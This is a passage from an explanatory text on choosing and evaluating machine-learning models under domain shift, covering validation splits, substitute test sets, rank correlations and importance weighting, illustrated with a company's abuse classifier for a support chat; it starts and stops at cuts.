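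If the company wants to choose between models and also estimate the winner's error in a new domain, it must keep the two steps separate. Leinonen and colleagues suggest nested leave-source-out, in which an outer loop holds out one source for the final test and an inner loop chooses the settings by leave-one-domain-out among the rest. With five sources and 20 combinations of settings, this takes 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 training runs, plus five to retrain with the winning settings. With the company's three sources, it takes only 120 runs plus three for retraining, but each inner model learns from a single source. The company would do better to pool the two remaining sources to choose settings and use the held-out source only for the estimate.

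### Splits without domain labels

Sometimes nobody recorded where the examples came from, or the recorded domains do not capture the differences that matter. A hospital's name, for instance, gives little information about how its laboratory prepared each tissue sample. In *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, Napoli and White (2024) create an artificial shift by making the training and validation sets as different as possible.

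The method first trains a neural network on all the source data and uses it to turn each example into a list of numbers, or features. It then divides the examples into two clusters, one for training and one for validation. Each class must make up the same share of both sets, since otherwise the clusters might simply separate the classes. The method measures the difference between the sets by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between their average features after a mathematical transformation. The simplest version omits the transformation and becomes ordinary k-means clustering with two clusters.

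Clustering maximizes this distance because of an identity:

MMD² = [n / (n_T × n_V)] × (total spread − spread within the two sets)

Here n_T and n_V are the sizes of the training and validation sets, n is their sum, and spread is the sum of squared distances from the average. Because the sizes and the total spread are fixed, the averages are farthest apart when each set is as compact as possible.

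For example, four messages with values 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a single feature have a total spread of 65. Splitting them into {1, 2} and {9, 10} leaves a spread of 1 within the sets, so MMD² = (4/4) × (65 − 1) = 64, and the averages are 8 apart. Splitting them into {1, 9} and {2, 10} leaves a spread of 64 within the sets, and the averages are only 1 apart.

If the company clustered its messages, they might divide mainly into short and long ones. A validation set of only short messages would favour Model B, with an error rate of 12% against 20% for Model A, provided both models kept those rates when trained without short messages. Model B is the better choice for the chat, but both figures would overstate the error there.

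Napoli and White tested the method on six datasets, including tumours in tissue slides, whale calls and camera-trap pictures. They compared it with random splits, leave-one-domain-out and oracle selection. For each split, they also used labelled target data to pick the best of the models trained on it, and measured how good that model was.

| Split | Accuracy of the chosen model | Accuracy with oracle selection from the same split | Shortfall |
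|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7% | 80.1% | 5.4 points |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 75.6% | 76.9% | 1.3 points |
| Clustering, simplest version | 77.7% | 80.4% | 2.7 points |
| Clustering, with transformation | 77.0% | 80.2% | 3.2 points |

Napoli and White scaled the results on each dataset by the gap between random splits and oracle selection. Clustering closed about half of that gap and leave-one-domain-out closed 28%, but the margin of error for leave-one-domain-out was wide enough that clustering may not be better. They deliberately picked datasets and training methods with a large gap, so a typical project would probably gain less.

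Leave-one-domain-out looks better in the last column than it does on accuracy. It came closest to the best model available to it, but the models it had to choose from were worse because they had learned from fewer domains. Its shortfall may also be small partly because there was less to gain from choosing well among weaker models. Napoli and White suggest that this loss of training data may explain why leave-one-domain-out did badly in DomainBed, but that doesn't fit well because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrained the chosen models on all the source domains. A more likely reason is that the best settings changed when the missing domain returned, as in the Colored MNIST example.

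Larger differences between training and validation data were associated with better choices on five of the six datasets and with worse choices on PACS, though each comparison had only five data points. Napoli and White warn against splitting data to create such differences when a shift is unlikely, because a random split would then represent the target better.

Researchers have tried other artificial shifts. *GeNeX* (2026) describes a clustering method that lets users set how far apart the training and test sets are, which is useful for stress tests. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) covers the case of a single source, where leave-one-domain-out is impossible. Validating on altered versions of the source images led to better choices of model than validating on the unaltered images. All such splits depend on the artificial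 shift having something in common with the real one, so none of them would prepare the company for a stricter rule about abuse.

### Matching distances on a map

Map makers have argued over how different the held-out data should be from the training data. They might measure forest biomass at a few hundred sites and use a model to predict it everywhere else. Nearby sites tend to be alike, so a random split overestimates the model's accuracy if the sites cluster along roads and most of the map is far from them.

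Spatial cross-validation, a common remedy, holds out whole blocks of land or removes all training sites within a certain radius of each test site. This resembles leave-one-domain-out and can make the test too hard. If the measured sites cover the region evenly, most places on the map have one nearby, so a test without close neighbours is harder than the real task.

Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed a compromise in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*. They compute how far each place on the map is from the nearest measured site. Then they hold out one measured site at a time and compute how far it is from the nearest site still in the training data. If places on the map are typically 10 km from a measured site but held-out sites are only 1 km from the training data, they remove training sites near the held-out ones until the two distributions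 of distances match as closely as possible. In their simulations, the method gave reliable estimates in every scenario. Removing training sites within a fixed radius worked well for predicting a new area but generally failed in the other scenarios.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) had already objected to spatial cross-validation in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of places, so measuring a random sample of them gives an unbiased estimate, however similar neighbouring places are. In their experiment with biomass maps, ordinary cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation also had problems when the sites were strongly clustered, but spatial cross-validation still did worse.

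The experiment came before distance matching, so it does not show that the newer method fails. But a random sample from the target is still preferable to any clever split, because it works even if distance is a poor guide to difficulty. Testers should collect a random sample when they can, as the company can once its chat is open. They can use distance matching when they cannot, such as for a map of a region that nobody can afford to survey again.

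If the company had unlabelled chat messages, it could apply the idea to text by measuring how far a typical chat message is from the nearest training message in some numerical representation of meaning. If that distance were about the same as for a review when the company holds out all the reviews, the 15% error on reviews might be a better guide to the error on chat than the 12% average. It would still be only a rough guide, since the distance doesn't measure how the moderators label abuse.

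### Is the held-out domain really new?

Holding out a domain keeps it out of a team's own training data. But most teams now start from a model that someone else pretrained on a large, general dataset, which may contain data similar to the held-out domain.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem in the datasets that DomainBed made standard. Methods tested on these datasets usually start with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The researchers compared two ways of adapting such a network. Fine-tuning changes the whole network to suit the source domains, while linear probing changes only the last layer and so relies much more on what the network learned from ImageNet.

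On OfficeHome, a dataset of household objects, linear probing averaged 67.9% accuracy in the held-out domain and fine-tuning 65.5%, so learning more from the source domains had made the network worse. On PACS, the two methods scored about the same when the held-out domain was photos (97.7% and 97.4%), but when it was sketches, linear probing scored 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. In general, linear probing did relatively well when the held-out pictures resembled ImageNet. Its advantage disappeared when Yu and colleagues started from networks that had been trained on images without labels.

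They interpret this as leakage of information about the test domain. The results suggest that much of the accuracy on photos came from pretraining rather than from the source domains. Whether such pretraining invalidates a test depends on the test's purpose. A researcher who wants to know which training method works best on new domains should avoid it. A company that will use the pretrained model anyway can include the accuracy gained from pretraining, as long as its target resembles the pretraining data about as much as the held-out domain does.

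Oracle selection also causes leakage, because it uses labels from the hidden domain to choose the model. Even researchers who do not openly use it may narrow the range of settings after seeing test results. Yu and colleagues found that the advantage from oracle selection shrank by 35% to 79% when the same settings had to be used for three test domains instead of one. They recommend testing each model on several new domains.

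When researchers repeated the comparison of ten training methods with label-free pretraining and, where possible, two test domains at a time, some rankings changed a lot. RSC moved from seventh place to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth with one type of network. SWAD stayed first throughout. The ranks exaggerate the differences, though, since the methods in fourth to ninth place were only 1.1 points apart.

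A new domain is even harder to find when the model was trained on web data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. CLIP models often do well on drawings and other styles that are missing from ImageNet, but the web contains plenty of drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore built subsets of LAION, a huge set of captioned web images, that left out the styles in the test sets. Training CLIP on these subsets showed that a significant part of its performance came from training examples in the same style as the test images.

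The company's abuse classifier may have a similar advantage on its three sources. If it starts from a language model trained on web text, the training data probably included many forum posts, news comments and reviews, but far fewer private support chats. Holding out the 10,000 reviews does not undo that earlier training, so the held-out scores could be too optimistic even if the company splits its own data perfectly. Its customer emails would be a harder test in this respect, since they are as private as the chats.

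## Judging a substitute when target data are missing

Before the support chat opens, the company has no chat messages to label, but it has years of customer emails. These could serve as a substitute test set, meaning test data from outside the target domain used when target data are missing or costly.

Whether a score on a substitute carries over to the target depends on whether a similar process produces the inputs and the same rule produces the labels. A shared topic, format or task name can make a substitute look right without ensuring either. For example, a public dataset of "abusive messages to companies" has the right topic, but its makers may have found the messages by searching for swear words, and people who complain in public write partly for an audience.

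*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes an extreme case from a widely used collection of true and fake news. DistilBERT, a small language model, had an F1 of 0.9999 on validation articles but 0.26 on test articles about other topics. It had learned to recognise where texts came from, which distinguished fake from true articles in the validation data but was unreliable on new topics. Much of the drop was due to the decision threshold. The AUC on the new topics was still 0.95, and the best threshold would have raised the F1 to 0.80, but finding it would have required labelled articles on those topics.

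### Common substitutes

Ng's website pictures of cats are one kind of substitute. The company has several others, and each tends to differ from the target data in a different way.

| Substitute | Example for the support chat | What it tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Public posts complaining about the company | Who writes, for which audience, and what survives moderation |
| Simulated data | Messages from a program that fills in templates | Variety, since the program produces only what its designers thought of |
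| Translated data | A Spanish support chat translated into English | Insults, idioms, spelling mistakes and local references |
| Staged data | Employees pretending to be angry customers | How often abuse occurs and how obvious it is |
| Model-written data | Chats that a language model writes on request | Style, and the origin of the labels, which come from the request rather than from a moderator |
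| Public benchmark | A dataset of abusive tweets | The labelling rule, the share of abuse and the period |

Simulated changes are easy to control, so they help show what breaks a model, but they are a weaker guide to how it will handle natural changes. Stanford AI Lab's introduction to WILDS mentions a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

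### Absolute score or ranking

The company might want to know how many mistakes Model B will make in the chat, or only whether Model B will make fewer than Model A. Talwar calls the first aim evaluation and the second benchmarking. A substitute can be good enough for benchmarking but not for evaluation. For example, the test set with 50% short messages ranked Model B first but understated both models' errors.

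To check a ranking, the tester needs several models with scores on both datasets. Suppose there are five:

| | Accuracy on substitute | Rank | Accuracy on target | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 91% | 1 | 70% | 3 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 89% | 2 | 74% | 1 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 88% | 3 | 69% | 4 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 85% | 4 | 72% | 2 | 2 |
| Model 5 | 80% | 5 | 60% | 5 | 0 |

The substitute overstates accuracy by 13 to 21 points, so it is useless as an absolute score. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order, measures how well it ranks the models. With n models and differences in rank d,

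ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Without Model 5, they still add up to 10, but ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. All of the agreement came from Model 5, which nobody would have picked. Among the four serious candidates, the substitute is no better than picking at random, and choosing the model it ranks first, Model 1, loses 4 points of accuracy compared with Model 2.

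Even the correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence, because five models in random order would reach it 22.5% of the time. A tester should therefore compute the correlation among plausible candidates, use as many of them as possible, and also report how much accuracy is lost by choosing the model that scores best on the substitute.

### Model-written documents and translated exams

Bommarito (2026) measured both uses on one substitute, *SHELF*, a collection of 62,899 documents that language models wrote for testing how well software sorts library texts. One of its tasks is to assign each document to one of 21 subjects. Bommarito compared SHELF with two natural collections: passages from the free online library Project Gutenberg and catalogue records from university libraries.

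Absolute scores on SHELF did not match those on the Gutenberg passages or the catalogue records. A simple word-counting classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.88 when trained and tested on SHELF, but only 0.51 when trained and tested on the Gutenberg passages and 0.56 on the catalogue records. When trained on SHELF and tested on Gutenberg, it scored 0.32. A small part of the gap arises because the model-written documents named their own subject about three times as often as the Gutenberg passages did. In a separate test with 21 other models, deleting words that gave away the subject lowered the average score by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg.

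Rankings carried over much better. Across 24 models that turn text into numerical representations, the rank correlation with SHELF was 0.870 for Gutenberg and 0.765 for the catalogue records. The two natural collections had a rank correlation of 0.958 with each other. When Bommarito left out three weak models, the correlation between SHELF and the catalogue records fell to 0.655, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.93. As in the five-model example, some of the agreement came from models that were too weak to be realistic choices.

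Translation can preserve a ranking too, if the content matches. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested 29 language models on machine translations of MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam, and on tests that people had written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured agreement between rankings by Kendall's tau, roughly the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.89 for Swedish university entrance and professional exams, so about 95% of pairs kept their order. For questions about Swedish people and events, it was 0.51, or about 75% of pairs. Those questions were also the only ones that required a written answer, so the change of format may partly explain the lower agreement.

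The models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones on nearly any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated exam predicted the native score better than model size and a reading test in the same language did. It clearly did for the Swedish exams. For the Danish citizenship test, tau was fairly high at 0.82, but the translated exam explained less than 1% more of the variation in scores. The high tau mostly reflected which models were strong overall, so a tester who saw only that figure would have overestimated how much the translation added.

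### ImageNetV2 and accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence that model rankings carry over to new test data better than scores do comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, now called ImageNetV2, to replicate the original as closely as possible. They took photos from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, gave paid annotators the original instructions and selected 10,000 images.

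Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The relation between old and new accuracy was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 68.6% on the new ones. The order of the models hardly changed. The model that had been first came third and the one that had been fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. The two weakest models kept their ranks.

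One suspect was overfitting, since researchers had tuned models on the old images for years. But later models had had more chances to overfit, and they lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost exactly the original accuracies by using only the easiest candidates from their pool. If such a careful copy is 11 points off, a looser substitute has little claim to give the right absolute score. (*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites this work as showing that rankings fall apart, which is the reverse of what it found.)

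Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere in more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. Because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, they stretched both axes with the probit transform, which converts an accuracy into the matching point on a normal curve. For many pairs of datasets, the models fell close to a straight line. The share of variation it explained (R²) was 0.99 for two image benchmarks from different sources, 0.98 for satellite pictures from later years and 0.88 for animal pictures from new camera traps. More training data, longer training and different settings mostly moved models along the line.

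The line differs for every pair of datasets, so a tester without target labels does not know its slope or height. The tester can use it to rank models but not to estimate their absolute scores. Even a high R² does not guarantee that the top-ranked model is the best one. If the models' target accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, an R² of 0.99 still leaves typical errors of 1 point, enough to reverse the order of two good models. In the experiment with simulated data, models that estimated the position of household objects stayed on a line when the lighting and textures changed. However, both sets of images were computer renderings, so the experiment did not test whether the line holds between renderings and photographs.

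Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. Models that were all 95% accurate on tumour slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

Labelling errors can also change a model's measured effective robustness, which is its distance above or below the line. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) based the line on 67 ordinary classifiers tested on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. On average, 22 models that match images with text scored 3.7 points below the line with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected ones, although the images and the models' answers were the same. Anyone using the original labels would have concluded that these models cope unusually badly with hard images.

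### Why a better score can mean a worse model

A feature that helps a model in one domain can hurt it in another. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model used to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on such images but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

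Swear words could play the same part for the company. Suppose a classifier follows them in a share w of messages and goes by the meaning in the rest. On forum posts, going by swear words gives the right answer 95% of the time. In the chat it does so only 60% of the time, because customers mostly swear about the product, which the policy allows. Going by the meaning is right 85% of the time in both places. Then

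forum accuracy = 0.95w + 0.85(1 − w) = 0.85 + 0.10w

chat accuracy = 0.60w + 0.85(1 − w) = 0.85 − 0.25w

A classifier with w = 0.2 scores 87% on the forum and 80% in the chat, while one with w = 0.8 scores 93% and 65%. If the candidates differ only in w, ranking them by forum score reverses their order in the chat. If they have the same w but differ in how well they handle meaning, both scores rise together. The correlation between forum and chat scores therefore depends on the models being compared as well as on the two domains.

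This helps to explain why several large studies never saw a reversal. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to the tumour slides with ten pretrained networks, retraining only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The differences at the familiar hospitals were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers also trained versions that had to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted all the networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes, which is closer to how earlier studies had chosen their models. They found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

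A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one in a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for images on which this correlation was as negative as possible. It found a subset of 55,000 images, or 77%, with a correlation of −0.60.

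A model that is 2 points worse than another on 77% of the images and 10 points better on the other 23% is still about 0.8 points better overall. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, so a hospital with many such patients could choose a worse model for them by relying on the average.

The algorithm searched for the worst subset, so the result shows that such subsets exist, not that a hospital is likely to encounter one. The images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak correlation, so the search did not simply collect hard images. The subsets also varied widely in size, and in the PACS dataset only about 6% of the test images showed a clear reversal. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could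 be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. This is a stronger claim than a negative correlation, which describes a tendency across many models and does not necessarily mean that the best one on average becomes the worst.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark on which accuracy stays on the line cannot show whether models rely on such features, because relying on them does not lower accuracy there. A second forum would therefore be a poor test of the swear-word problem. Models would rank in the same order as on the first forum, and the company would learn nothing about how they handle customers who swear about a broken kettle.

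Nobody can estimate how often a ranking on substitute data fails to hold on the target, because there is no random sample of substitutes and targets. Recent results vary a lot. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026), the rank correlation between validation data and shifted data was 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks about molecules, but 0.01 and −0.10 on two others, Amylase and Hydrophobic Core. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on the practical tasks such tests might stand in for. Models typically moved six or seven places, and the top three had little overlap.

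### Checking the customer emails

The company can start by comparing its emails with the specification for the chat, line by line. The emails are private messages from the same customers about the same products, and the moderators can label them by the chat policy. But most emails are long, while 70% of chat messages are short. The company can correct for that by giving short emails more weight, if it has enough of them. It has no way to correct for kinds of messages missing from the emails, such as a customer's angry reply when an agent takes ten minutes to answer.

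Next, the company needs a small target sample, perhaps from a trial of the chat. Suppose Model B gets 9% of the weighted emails wrong, and the moderators then label 200 chat messages, each from a different customer. If Model B gets 22 of them wrong, its measured error is 11%, plus or minus about 4.3 percentage points. That range includes the emails' 9%, but also 15%. If Model B had got 40 wrong, the range would have been about 14% to 26%, and the company would have had to stop using the email score as an estimate for the chat.

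The same 200 messages are more useful for ranking the models. Model B's true lead is 4.7 points, so it would score higher than Model A in about nine out of ten samples of this size. If the company had more candidates, it could use the emails to discard the clearly weak ones, like Model 5 in the earlier example, and compare the rest on chat messages.

But 200 random messages will contain only about two abusive ones, far too few to check a model's sensitivity, the share of abusive messages it catches. For that, the company still depends on the emails, and its report should say so. Giving only an error rate of 9% would be misleading. A fuller report would read "9% error on customer emails, weighted to the chat's mix of lengths and labelled by the chat policy; 11% ± 4 on 200 trial messages; sensitivity measured on emails only."

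Sometimes it is better not to report a score. If the launch depends on an absolute standard, such as catching 90% of abuse, and the only substitute data were labelled by a different rule or contain insults that employees made up, the score may be too high or too low by an unknown amount. A manager who reads "98% sensitivity" will probably remember the figure and forget that it came from substitute data. The company should report the sensitivity as unknown and have people read the messages until it has enough real abuse to measure it. It can still act on a bad result. If a model misses 40% of the blatant insults that employees invent, the company can reject it without waiting to test it on customers' subtler ones.

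## Estimating target performance with few or no target labels

Within days of opening the support chat, the company will have thousands of customer messages, but its moderators will have labelled few or none of them. Even unlabelled messages show how common each kind of input is. Under certain assumptions, these frequencies are enough to turn a score on old test data into an estimate of the error in the chat.

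### Importance weighting

Let p_S(x) be the probability of an input x in the labelled test data, p_T(x) its probability in the target domain, and r(x) the model's expected loss on x. The target risk is the average of r(x) over target inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns it into an average over the test data:

R_T = Σ p_T(x) × r(x) = Σ p_S(x) × [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × r(x) = E_S[(p_T(x) / p_S(x)) × loss]

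The ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) is the importance weight of x, the number of times more common x is in the target domain than in the test data. The company can compute the last average with labels it already has. For 1,000 messages from the pooled test set, the calculation for Model A looks like this:

| | Test messages | Share of test set | Share of chat | Weight | Errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
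| Short | 200 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 40 | 140 |
| Long | 800 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | | 80 | 155 |

The unweighted error is 8.0% and the weighted error is 15.5%, which is Model A's error rate in the chat.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on 200 short messages. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size:

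(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (200 × 3.5² + 800 × 0.375²) ≈ 390

The weighted score is therefore about as precise as a direct test on 390 labelled chat messages would be.

The derivation uses the same r(x) for both domains, which is justified under covariate shift but not under concept shift. Suppose the chat's stricter rule raises Model A's error on short messages from 20% to 30%. The true error in the chat is then 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 22.5%, but the estimate stays at 15.5% because it uses no labels from the chat. Labelling 200 random chat messages would probably expose the problem, since the company would expect 45 errors, or 22.5% plus or minus about 6 points.

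### Overlap and density ratios

The overlap condition requires every input that occurs in the chat to have some chance of occurring in the test data, because the formula divides by p_S(x). Suppose 10% of chat messages are angry replies to a slow agent, the test data contain nothing like them, and Model A gets 15.5% of all other messages wrong. Its true error could be anywhere from 14% to 24%, depending on how many of the angry replies it gets wrong, and weighting cannot narrow that range.

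The estimate also becomes less precise when the test data contain few examples of a kind that is common in the target domain. If only 10 of the 1,000 test messages were short, each short message would have a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would be about 20.

With only two kinds of message, the company can find the weights by counting. For free text or images, testers usually train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its probabilities into weights:

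weight = (n_S / n_T) × P(target | x) / P(source | x)

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs. With 1,000 test messages and 4,000 unlabelled chat messages, 200 short messages would come from the test set and 2,800 from the chat. The odds that a short message comes from the chat are 14 to 1, so its weight is 14 × 1,000/4,000 = 3.5, as before.

A classifier can be too good at telling chat messages from test messages. If most chat messages contain an order number, it may recognise nearly all of them by that alone. Almost every test message then gets a weight near zero, even though order numbers may have nothing to do with abuse. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a remedy that estimates the weights from slices of the data, such as short and long messages, that capture only the shifts relevant to the model's loss. But leaving out a feature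 that affects the loss biases the estimate, and it is hard to know which features matter without target labels.

### When the share of abuse changes

Label shift needs a different correction. Because it leaves a detector's sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the share of messages the detector flags reveals the share of abuse, π:

share flagged = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

If the detector from the precision example (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) flags 5.85% of chat messages, then π = (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1%, which gives a precision of 15.4% without any chat labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola extended this idea to many classes in 2018.

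The estimate is fragile when abuse is rare. If the detector's specificity in the chat were really 94%, it would flag 6.84% of messages, and the company would conclude that 2.2% were abusive, more than twice the true share.

### Weighted validation for choosing models

In 2007, Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues proposed importance-weighted cross-validation, which runs ordinary cross-validation on the source data but multiplies each held-out example's loss by its importance weight. If the weights are correct, this gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk, which a team can use to choose between models.

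*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) identifies two weaknesses in the original method. When the weights are unknown, the method estimates them by fitting a normal distribution to the inputs, which describes images and text poorly. The variance of its estimate also has no upper limit, because a few examples can have very large weights.

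Their alternative, deep embedded validation (DEV), computes the weights from the features that a neural network has learned instead of from the raw inputs. Many adaptation methods train the network to make source and target features similar, which brings the weights closer to 1. Using features requires assuming that examples with the same features have the same expected loss in both domains. A network could violate this assumption by giving abusive chat messages the same features as harmless forum posts.

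DEV then reduces the variance with a control variate, a quantity whose true average the tester knows. Here it is the weight itself, which averages exactly 1 over the source distribution. Suppose a random test sample happens to contain 220 short messages and 780 long ones, and Model A again gets 20% and 5% of them wrong. The weighted error is 16.9%, which is too high, but the average weight is 1.0625, which shows that the sample has too many heavily weighted messages. DEV subtracts a multiple of the excess:

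0.1686 − 0.218 × (1.0625 − 1) = 0.155

The factor 0.218 is the covariance between the weighted losses and the weights, divided by the variance of the weights. The correction removes all the variance here because there are only two kinds of message. In general, the fraction of the variance it removes equals the squared correlation between the weighted loss and the weight.

You et al. tested DEV on VisDA, in which a network learns from computer-generated pictures and must classify photographs. The model selected with DEV was 72.4% accurate, close to the 72.6% from oracle selection. Selecting by source error gave 66.4%, and importance-weighted cross-validation gave 54.7%. DEV without the control variate gave 70.2%.

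Later comparisons were less favourable. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested label-free scores on 51 pairs of domains, including images, text, tables and brain signals. DEV's correlation with target accuracy was at most 0.06, while plain importance weighting reached 0.56. Circular validation had the highest correlation, at 0.71. This method adapts a model to the target, uses its predicted labels to adapt back to the source, and checks how many of the original source labels it recovers.

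You and colleagues designed DEV for deep networks, but most of the adaptation methods in that benchmark did not use them. The correlations also pool all the datasets, so a score can get a high correlation by distinguishing easy datasets from hard ones, which doesn't help anyone choose a model for a particular dataset. Even the two best scores predicted target accuracy only loosely, since models with scores close to 1 had target accuracies anywhere from 50% to 100%.

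### Labels that exist only for some cases

Historical labels often cover only the cases that someone chose to check, such as approved loan applicants. Suppose moderators had labelled 10% of the short messages and 50% of the long ones in the test set. Model A would then have 4 errors on the 20 labelled short messages and 20 on the 400 labelled long ones, for an apparent error rate of 5.7%.

The company can correct for the selection and the shift by dividing each importance weight by the chance that someone labelled the message. Each labelled short message gets a weight of 3.5/0.1 = 35 and each long one 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. With 4 errors on short messages and 20 on long ones, the weighted errors add up to 4 × 35 + 20 × 0.75 = 155 per 1,000 messages, which is again 15.5%. But the effective sample size is only about 40, and one more error on a short message would raise the estimate by 3.5 percentage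 points.

Ulichney and Coston make this calculation more stable by adding a model that predicts the loss for any input. Their estimator has two parts:

estimate = average predicted loss on target inputs + weighted average of (actual loss − predicted loss) on labelled source cases

The second part corrects the predictions where labels exist. When the errors in the predicted losses and in the weights are small, the remaining bias depends only on their product. For example, if the predictions are off by 5 points and the weights by 10%, the bias is about half a point. With enough data, and if both sets of errors shrink fast enough, the method also gives valid confidence intervals.

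The estimator relies on four assumptions:

- Among source cases with the same recorded features, whether someone obtained a label does not depend on the outcome.
- The relation between features and outcomes is the same in the source and the target (covariate shift).
- Every kind of source case had some chance of getting a label.
- No kind of case is vastly more common in the target than in the source.

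Testers cannot check the first two assumptions directly from the data. The first is doubtful in medicine, where a doctor may order a test because a patient looks unwell in a way that nobody records. Testers can partly check the third by looking for groups with hardly any labels, and can judge whether the fourth is plausible by comparing the inputs in the two domains.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the US. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. In the first experiment, they used real patients but simulated the outcomes and the labelling, so they knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to be labelled. The new estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals.

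Its advantage was smaller in total error, which includes variance. A method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, and a method that corrected only for missing labels did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

The second experiment used real laboratory results, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. These results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For raised BNP, a marker of heart failure, the new estimates of the model's error were significantly higher than the uncorrected ones at two of the hospitals. The difference shows that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't show which estimate is right, because nobody knows the results for untested patients.

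In further simulations, the estimator performed fairly well when few patients of some kinds had labels or when the domains overlapped little. Like every other method in the comparison, it became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes, or when concept shift occurred.

### Choosing among 80,000 medical-imaging models

A team that only needs to pick the best of its models could use a label-free validator, a score that ranks models without target labels. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested 13 validators on medical-image models trained with unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a network learns from labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

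The study had eleven scenarios. In five, a model learned to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from one research project and was then tested on scans from another. Four involved pneumonia in chest X-rays from different collections, and two involved glaucoma in two types of eye image. The researchers trained ten adaptation algorithms at three strengths each and saved 50 versions of the model during each run. Including repeats, this produced over 80,000 trained models.

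Four of the validators, including importance-weighted cross-validation and DEV, used labelled source data. The other nine used only the models' outputs on target images, for example by rewarding confident predictions. Xiong and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%.

| How they chose the model | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
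| Best label-free validator in each scenario | 78.2% |
| Average of the predictions of many validators' choices | 78.0% |
| Accuracy on 5 labelled brain scans, or 1% of the larger sets | 74.8% |
| Accuracy on 15 labelled brain scans, or 3% of the larger sets | 78.0% |
| Accuracy on 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the larger sets | 79.5% |
| Oracle selection | 84.5% |

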